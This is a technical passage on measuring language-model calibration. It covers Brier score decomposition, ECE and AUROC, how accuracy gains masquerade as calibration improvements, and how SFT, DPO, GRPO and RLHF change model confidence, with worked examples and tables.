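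A bootstrap interval does not correct the bias in the reliability term. Each resample keeps the sampling noise of the original data and adds more, so the interval can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer a better check. They assume the stated confidences are true, simulate right and wrong outcomes from them many times, and refit the curve each time. The spread of the simulated curves shows how much miscalibration would appear by chance. The model's own curve is evidence of miscalibration only where it falls outside that spread.

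## When higher accuracy looks like better calibration

When training makes a language model more accurate, its ECE and Brier score usually fall, even if its confidence has not changed. The term of the Brier score that improves depends on which outcome the confidence is meant to predict.

### The true option and the model's own success

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the model's probabilities with the correct option, or compare its confidence with whether its own answer is right. In ordinary classification, the outcomes are labels fixed before any model sees the data, so the uncertainty term does not depend on the classifier, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. If the outcome is whether the model answered correctly, training changes the outcomes. The uncertainty term is then a(1 − a), where *a* is the model's accuracy, and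 it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. It says yes half the time and always gives its answer a confidence of 0.95. Training raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%, equally on the yes questions and the no questions, and leaves its confidence at 0.95. ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The Brier score splits as follows.

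| Outcome | Training | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether yes is true | Before | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| Whether yes is true | After | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0925 |
| Whether the model is right | Before | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| Whether the model is right | After | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0925 |

The Brier score improves by 0.18 whether the outcome scored is the true option or the model's own success, and 0.06 of that comes from the reliability term. If the outcome is the true option, the other 0.12 is a gain in resolution, because the questions to which the model gives a high probability of yes now differ more from the rest in how often yes is correct. If the outcome is the model's own success, the 0.12 is a fall in uncertainty, and resolution stays at zero. Both decompositions are correct. The model has learned something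 about the world, but users still can't tell which of its answers to doubt, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.95.

The totals match only because there are two options. With more options, the Brier score usually sums the squared errors over all of them, so it differs from a score for the chosen answer alone. Open-ended questions have no list of options, so the only thing to predict is whether the model's answer is correct.

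The reliability term fell because accuracy rose while confidence stayed at 0.95. The improvement is real in the sense that someone who takes 0.95 at face value is now less misled. But on harder questions, if the trained model still reported 0.95 and was again right only 70% of the time, its ECE would return to 0.25. And if its accuracy passed 95%, further gains in accuracy would make its calibration worse.

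Sampling adds a complication, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate confidence in a single response from confidence that the model will solve the question. Let μ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly and *s* its confidence, the same for every attempt. They show that the expected Brier score over single responses is

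average of (s − μ)² + average of μ(1 − μ)

The second part comes from the randomness of the model's answers, so training that makes the answers more consistent reduces it. For example, if a model solves a question 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.6, its expected score is 0.24. If training makes it solve the question every time, with a confidence of 0.9, the score falls to 0.01. But its confidence, which used to match its success rate exactly, is now 0.1 below it.

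### How accuracy moves ECE and the Brier score

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives general formulas for a model with accuracy *a* that always has confidence *q*:

ECE = |a − q|

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

At q = 0.95, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the Brier score by 0.009. It also lowers ECE by 0.01, until accuracy reaches 95%.

Confidence doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers and the same distribution on their wrong ones, and differ only in how many answers are right. If every bin is overconfident for both models, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, by

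(difference in accuracy) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidences on right and wrong answers. With averages of 0.97 and 0.90, a gain of 20 points in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.186. AUROC does not change at all, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

The effect is large in practice. The same paper compared smaller models with larger ones, and models with extended reasoning on and off, across five benchmarks. The difference in accuracy between two models correlated at −0.67 with the difference in their ECE.

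One remedy is to reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In the yes/no example, each of the trained model's right answers counts 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78 times and each wrong one counts 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 times. Its weighted ECE is then 0.25, the same as before training. A stricter remedy keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. At least one of these methods reversed the ECE ranking in about half of 120 comparisons. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten points.

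Reweighting assumes that the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers would each stay the same if accuracy changed. Training can easily break this assumption. If it mainly corrects the errors the model was least confident about, the remaining errors will mostly be confident ones, and tripling their weight makes the trained model look worse than it is. The reweighted score is therefore best used as a check on the raw score.

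Accuracy and ECE can also rise together. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two methods of computing a system's probabilities on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests that the system must sort by purpose. For a system called Laya, the second method raised accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered the Brier score from 0.884 to 0.841, but ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.124 (95% interval for the increase, 0.044 to 0.096). The Brier score covered the probabilities of all the categories, while ECE compared the confidence in the top category with whether that category was correct. With the first method, Laya was right only 23.8% of the time and its confidence was about as low, so it was well calibrated despite its poor accuracy.

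### One model trained in three ways

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a controlled comparison of SFT, DPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, one with each method, for 1,600 steps each on the same data. GRPO is an RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

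They tested the models on seven tasks. Four were classification tasks, where the confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. The other three were school mathematics problems and trivia questions with and without supporting documents. For these, the confidence was a form of P(True), the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judged its own answer. The averages over all seven tasks were:

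| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT, GRPO and DPO all raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but only SFT clearly improved AUROC, which stayed flat under GRPO and fell under DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy.

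This explanation fits the four classification tasks, where GRPO raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average and lowered ECE by 2.6 points, while AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778. It doesn't fit the three tasks on which the model judged its own answers. GRPO raised accuracy on those by less than a point, yet ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.131 and AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.851. Overall AUROC stayed flat because the small loss on the classification tasks roughly offset the small gain on the self-judgment tasks.

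ECE and AUROC are only proxies for reliability and resolution, but Xie and colleagues also published the accuracy and average confidence of ten equal-sized bins for each task. We can use these to estimate the actual terms if we ignore variation within bins. The table shows the estimates for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and for TriviaQA without documents. The last column is resolution divided by uncertainty.

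| Task and model | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, before training | 0.817 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.131 | 17% |
| BoolQ, SFT | 0.839 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 17% |
| BoolQ, GRPO | 0.819 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.108 | 16% |
| BoolQ, DPO | 0.761 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 15% |
| TriviaQA, before training | 0.829 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.248 | 33% |
| TriviaQA, SFT | 0.908 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.249 | 51% |
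| TriviaQA, GRPO | 0.869 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.248 | 42% |
| TriviaQA, DPO | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.249 | 40% |

GRPO on BoolQ is close to the example of constant confidence. Both before and after training, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten bins. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.7%, and ECE fell by almost the same amount, from 0.149 to 0.120. The model's probabilities still contained a ranking, since before training accuracy rose from 65% to nearly 100% across those nine bins, but the differences in confidence were too small to show at three decimal places.

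On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed under GRPO (54.2% before, 54.4% after), so it can't explain the improvement in calibration. A more likely cause is the training data, which included questions asking the model to judge its own answers. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each incorrect one. A model maximizes that reward by saying "Yes" whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong and "No" otherwise, which pushes its confidence toward 0 or 1, with a jump at 50%. The bins show this pattern. Before training, confidence jumped from 0.23 to 0.98 between bins with accuracies of 24% and 34%. After GRPO, it jumped from 0.01 to 0.96 between bins with accuracies of 44% and 67%. Training improved calibration by moving the jump closer to 50% accuracy, but confidence was still mostly near 0 or 1.

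DPO's lower average AUROC comes mostly from the mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the same problems, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% and ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047. Reporting only accuracy and ECE would therefore have shown two improvements and omitted the drop in AUROC.

The comparison has several limits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the GRPO results show the effect of additional reinforcement learning, and the SFT results show how well SFT repairs a model that has already had it. Neither shows what happens to a base model. All three copies were trained on the training portions of the test benchmarks, including the same kind of self-evaluation later used to measure confidence, so comparisons among them are fairer than comparisons with the starting model. The rejected responses in the DPO pairs were random wrong labels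 or, for mathematics and trivia, empty strings, rather than responses chosen by human judgment. Xie and colleagues give no intervals for these results, so small differences such as 0.806 against 0.809 mean little.

### A better score with less discrimination

The uncertainty term can also mislead when the outcome doesn't depend on the model, if the questions change. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models 3,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without any further information. Half concerned markets that resolved by the end of 2024, before the training cutoffs of the Claude models, and half concerned markets that resolved after June 2025. They decomposed the Brier score of Claude Opus for each group:

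| Term | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus scored better on events it could not have read about, although its resolution was lower, as one would expect from a model that could no longer recall the outcomes. Better calibration and a less even split between yes and no in the later markets together outweighed this loss. The less even split lowered the uncertainty term by 0.018, which alone is more than the total improvement of 0.014.

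Comparing each score with that of a constant forecast of the overall rate removes the difference in uncertainty. Opus beat that forecast by 0.026 before the cutoff and by 0.022 after it, so it did slightly worse on the later events by this standard. The 95% intervals for resolution overlap (0.040 to 0.061 before, 0.027 to 0.045 after), so the loss of discrimination is less certain than it looks from the averages alone.

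### Why resolution needs normalizing

Resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term. Prati and Johari point out that forecasts reach this maximum when they separate the outcomes perfectly. For a model predicting its own success, the maximum is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A model that identified every one of its errors at both accuracies would therefore have less than half as much resolution at 90%.

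The simplest correction is to divide resolution by uncertainty, which is the maximum resolution possible. On BoolQ, SFT lowered resolution from 0.023 to 0.017 while AUROC rose. The ratio stayed at 17%, so resolution fell because its maximum fell.

Low accuracy has the same effect as high accuracy, because a(1 − a) is also small when *a* is near zero. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that Qwen3-14B's answer was right. Its Brier score was 0.081 on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time, and 0.076 on SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, where it was right 7% of the time. The probe's Brier score was slightly better on SimpleQA even though it achieved only about 7% of the possible resolution there, compared with 59% on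 TriviaQA. Always forecasting the model's overall accuracy on SimpleQA would have scored 0.061, which is better than the probe's score.

The same normalization works for the log score. Its uncertainty term is the entropy of correctness, and its resolution is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the ratio of the two to compare four models from 2024. Their accuracies on TriviaQA ranged from 48% to 63%, and Cacioli notes that normalizing made almost no difference to the comparison. This is because uncertainty changes little near 50% accuracy; a(1 − a) is 0.250 at 48% and 0.233 at 63%. Normalizing matters most when at least one model's accuracy is far from 50%, which is common after training on a benchmark.

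Dividing by uncertainty doesn't remove the influence of accuracy entirely. Take a model that gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. If its accuracy rises and those percentages stay the same, the results are:

| Accuracy | AUROC | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.21 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 8% |

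At 90% accuracy, even the low-confidence answers are right 75% of the time, so the two groups have less room to differ. Normalized resolution falls by half, but AUROC stays the same because the model separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Normalized resolution measures how much of the remaining uncertainty the confidence removes, which a user may also care about. Comparisons between models with very different accuracies should report both metrics.

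### A procedure for comparing two models

To find out what training changed, researchers can compare the model before and after it in six steps.

1. Give both models the same questions and grade their answers in the same way. The grader needs checking too, because post-training often changes how long answers are. Cacioli's first automatic grader often rejected right answers inside longer sentences and understated one model's accuracy by 13 points. After the correction, that model dropped from first to third of four in normalized information.

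2. Use the same source of confidence, with the same prompt, and keep only the questions for which both models gave a usable value. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B stated a readable confidence in only 72% of its responses on one benchmark. If a model tends to omit its confidence on hard questions, leaving those out for one model alone would change its accuracy and all three terms.

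3. Calculate reliability, resolution and uncertainty for both models and report the change in each, along with accuracy. Small samples favor the more accurate model, because chance inflates the reliability term less when accuracy is high. With 100 answers in ten bins and no real differences between bins, the inflation is about 0.021 at 70% accuracy and 0.009 at 90%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes corrections that reduce this bias but cannot remove it completely, and that make the estimates more variable.

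4. Recalibrate each model on one set of questions and score it on another. Berta and colleagues use the loss that remains as an estimate of the refinement loss. In the yes/no example, recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.70 before training and 0.90 after it, and the Brier scores become 0.21 and 0.09. The remaining difference of 0.12 comes entirely from accuracy, since resolution is zero in both cases. A recalibration method with one adjustable number, such as temperature scaling, is hard to overfit but may leave some miscalibration behind, which would then count as refinement loss.

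5. Divide each model's resolution by its uncertainty term, and report AUROC beside it. If accuracy changed by more than about ten points, reweight the answers to a common accuracy and check whether the conclusion survives.

6. Calculate paired bootstrap intervals for the differences. Li and colleagues show how much the pairing can matter. On the later markets, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 0.193, and Opus 4.6 had 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. The overlap suggests that the two can't be told apart. But the paired difference was 0.009, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017, so the newer model was probably slightly worse on these questions.

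## What supervised fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the same loss as pretraining, which is some reason to expect a calibrated base model to stay calibrated. Experimental results on this are mixed.

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss, which is the log score of each token in the example text. Because the log score is proper, a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving each token its true probability. If adjusting a model's confidence would lower its loss, training has not yet minimized that loss.

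### Calibration as local loss optimality

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a model locally loss-optimal with respect to a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss on test data. The adjustments that matter for calibration raise or lower the probability of the model's most likely answer, in all its wordings, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it.

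Take the earlier example of a model that puts 0.7 on its top answer to each of many questions but is right on only 60% of them. One adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.6 ÷ 0.7, and the probability of everything else by 0.4 ÷ 0.3. This lowers the confidence to 0.6 without changing which wordings of an answer the model prefers. The average loss on these questions falls by

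0.6 ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.023

which is the divergence d(0.7, 0.6) from the reliability term of the log score.

To see why this works in general, suppose the adjustment multiplies the probabilities of the top answer's wordings by e^t and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At t = 0, the derivative of the average loss with respect to t is confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small t of the right sign lowers the loss, and if they are equal, no t does, because the loss is convex in t. A model is therefore calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to loss-optimal.

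The theorem concerns only the reliability term, so a model can satisfy it with no resolution at all.

The theorem also doesn't explain why training would produce a calibrated model. That requires two more steps, neither fully proven. The first is that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. Earlier work proved the related result that if small networks can represent the adjustments, then once the loss is minimized over slightly larger networks, the adjustments can barely reduce it further. Real training runs aren't guaranteed to reach that minimum.

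The second step is that the adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities if it had the model's confidence in its eventual answer at each point in the response, but this doesn't show that training would produce such a circuit.

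The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. This is plausible for trivia and school mathematics because pretraining data is so broad, but Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

More than 650 evaluations tested the theory on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Confidence was the level of agreement among 50 responses to each question, and the outcome was whether the most common answer was right. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning.

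Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, as one would expect if the mechanism affects only the reliability term. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

The released post-trained models had usually been through several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B (2023): the base model, a version with SFT only, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since the DPO loss is not a proper score. But they tested only one model family with one SFT dataset, so the result shows that SFT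 can preserve calibration, not that it usually does.

#### Reasoning before answering

Even base models became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. They were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. A model that reasons first usually can't predict its final answer before it has written the reasoning, so the second step of the argument fails.

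The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right. If nearly every problem looks like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. A single response would still be right only 60% of the time, so 0.6 would be a good estimate of its accuracy.

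Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They trained five Qwen2.5 base models to state the answer they would have reached, without the reasoning, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The models that did this badly were also the ones with high calibration error. Most of these cases involved reasoning, but the smallest model also did badly when it answered in full sentences. The test doesn't need an answer key, so it could predict miscalibration on ungraded questions.

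### Evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration

Other experiments found that SFT itself harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, first compared released models with their base versions on MMLU and found the instruction-tuned versions visibly overconfident. They then fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. This training involved no preference tuning.

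Label smoothing changes the training target. Instead of aiming for probability 1 on the next token of the example, the model aims for slightly more than 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the whole vocabulary. This table gives ECE on MMLU without smoothing and then with it:

| Fine-tuned on | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
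| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether smoothing also affected how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

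The result casts some doubt on the idea that a proper loss is enough for calibration. Smoothed cross-entropy is not proper, because if a token's true probability is q, the loss is lowest at about 0.9q. If plain SFT had left these models calibrated on MMLU, smoothing should have made them underconfident, but it mostly corrected existing overconfidence.

Label smoothing doesn't help every model, and its benefit shrank for the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues prove that a model with a large vocabulary and small internal vectors has a limit on how concentrated its predictions can be. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) extends the experiment to versions of MMLU in other languages and again finds lower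 ECE with little loss of accuracy.

### Possible explanations for the disagreement

The choice of data affects calibration. In the table, Llama 3 8B has three times as much calibration error after training on Alpaca as after OpenHermes. In an older experiment, described in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on equal amounts of Alpaca, which GPT-3 had generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers had written. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did. Zhu and colleagues suspected that Alpaca's responses were too alike, and a plot of the responses by meaning showed tighter clusters than for OpenAssistant, but they did not test diversity separately from the other differences between the datasets. The choice of data can't explain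 all of the calibration error, since Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of about 0.35 after training on each of the three datasets.

Overfitting may be another cause. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ECE rose with nearly every additional pass through the data. On MMLU, the first pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later passes undid the gain. Training with LoRA, which changes the model less, kept the deterioration small. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for poor calibration in image classifiers fits this pattern. Developers of language models usually stop pretraining before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, whereas people who train classifiers often continue because the error rate is still falling. Making several passes through a small instruction dataset resembles classifier training in this respect. A direct test would track calibration alongside the loss on held-out instruction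 data, which neither experiment reports.

The test questions may also differ too much from the fine-tuning data. The theory predicts calibration only on data like that used in training, and an instruction dataset covers far less than a pretraining corpus. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, SFT used the training portions of the test benchmarks and ECE fell sharply, which supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues also attribute poor calibration to distribution shift. They cite a theorem in which the upper bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data rises as the model's internal features become more redundant, and earlier findings that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. However, the bound can rise without the error rising, and the theorem relies on strong assumptions about how the features are distributed.

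Finally, the experiments measured confidence in different ways. The Mistral comparison used agreement among samples, while Huang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that after SFT, scores based on token probability tend toward overconfidence relative to the quality of the output, while scores based on consistency across repeated outputs tend toward underconfidence. The same fine-tuned model could therefore look overconfident by one measure but not by the other.

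These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the data and the number of passes, because experimenters varied both directly. The explanations don't settle which training stage harms calibration most. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did no significant further damage after SFT, while in the Mistral comparison nearly all the damage came after SFT. Zhu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that fine-tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident, so its calibration had less room to get worse.

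### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

SFT also teaches a model to converse using a chat template, a format with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked whether this template causes the overconfidence. They compared six base and post-trained models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer tokens, and tested the post-trained models both with and without the template.

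| Average over six models | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Most of the increase in ECE appeared without the template, so the template explains only a small part of the problem. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with the template. It was wrong 42% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.42, as they would be if it had given every answer a confidence of 1.

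The conversation format matters more when researchers ask the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in the user's message, and that this extra confidence worsens calibration. On average, ECE for the model's "own" answers was 0.098 higher with P(True), 0.179 higher with stated percentages and 0.261 higher with verbal ratings. The confidences in the four options of a question should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, they summed to between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with stated percentages 11 points higher for its own answers.

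The experimenters placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, including options it would never have chosen, so the position of the text was enough to raise confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly trust whatever they have generated, but the models had not generated these answers. SFT could teach a model that text in that position is usually right, because the replies in its examples are mostly correct. Nobody has tested this by comparing checkpoints before and after SFT.

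The effect suggests an easy way to lower overconfidence without retraining: move the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. It is less clear whether this also improves separation. Some wrong options received almost no confidence as the user's answer but up to 0.6 as the model's own, so moving them into a user message should help, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC.

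### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions, offers another way to measure separation. Suppose a judge has to decide whether texts are the work of an AI or a human. The judge's **sensitivity**, written d′, is how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of text lies, in standard deviations. The **criterion**, written c, is how much evidence the judge requires before answering "AI". If H is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, F is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

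d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A judge with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A more cautious judge with H = 50% and F = 2.3% also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of 1.

Sensitivity resembles resolution, and the criterion resembles calibration, because a judge can fix a bad criterion without learning anything new about the texts. But the resemblance is loose. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that the Brier score doesn't decompose into sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is negative when the judge finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts, whereas resolution ignores direction. Unlike sensitivity, resolution also depends on how common each kind of text is.

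A good criterion is no evidence of good calibration, because the criterion is a single threshold and calibration concerns every level of confidence. Suppose a calibrated judge triples the log-odds of each confidence, so that 0.70 becomes 0.93 and 0.30 becomes 0.07. No confidence crosses 0.5 and their order stays the same, so c and d′ don't change, but the judge is now badly overconfident.

Good calibration does not imply good sensitivity. *System Switch* (2026) compares fast decision models on 600 questions about commands. The two best-calibrated models without task-specific training rank only in the middle by AUROC.

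### What happens to discrimination

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied signal detection theory to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers as the evidence and calculated d′ from its AUROC. Here d′ measures how well the model separates AI texts from human ones, not how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

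Laubrock also trained probes on the models' internal activations, and these separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the clues were plain in the texts. The models made little use of these clues in their own answers, which often had a d′ near or below zero.

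With the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Individual results varied with the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. For models with published checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. Later stages changed d′ very little.

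OLMo 2's sensitivity was already below zero and fell further after SFT. Its answers therefore held more information about authorship than before, but in reverse, so only someone with labeled texts could use it.

SFT had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest measurable d′ is 4.54. Laubrock also ran the same test on affirmative statements about various facts.

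| Statements and model | Probe, base model | Answer, base model | Answer, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Negated, Apertus 1.5 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Negated, OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
| Various facts, OLMo 2 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Various facts, Apertus 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| Various facts, OLMo 3 | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.35 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, even though a probe on their activations could tell true statements from false ones perfectly. SFT corrected this. It changed much less on the set of various facts, where the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate as the probes. OLMo 3 did not have this problem with negated statements, and its answers became slightly worse on both sets after SFT.

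The gap between the probe and the answer is a kind of grouping loss, because the model's activations contain information that its answer leaves out. No function of the old answer probabilities could recover that information, but SFT sometimes can, by changing how the model uses those activations to answer. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another. For authorship, copying activations at the positions of the text had no effect from the middle layers onward, while copying those at the positions after the text transferred the change. In other cases, the model's representation of the text also changed. In OLMo 2, activations at the negated statement itself accounted for up to 82% of the repair.

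Whether SFT helps or harms may depend on whether its examples teach the judgment being tested. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock's search found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news articles.

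| Test texts | d′ without the judgments | d′ with them |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The added examples greatly improved the answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the features that indicate AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing. Probes could still predict authorship from the activations about as well as before. The experiment did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official SFT had caused, perhaps because it used only about 2% of the conversations and trained with LoRA. The cause of that decline therefore remains unknown.

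## What preference tuning changes

The SFT loss rewards accurate token probabilities, at least on the training data. Preference tuning instead rewards responses that people like, which does not require the model's confidence to match its accuracy. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how a given reward would change the model's confidence.

### The solution to the RLHF objective

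RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from that model:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

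If r(y) is the reward, the best possible model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, includes this derivation.

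For two answers A and B, Z cancels out of the ratio:

ln(π*(A) ÷ π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β

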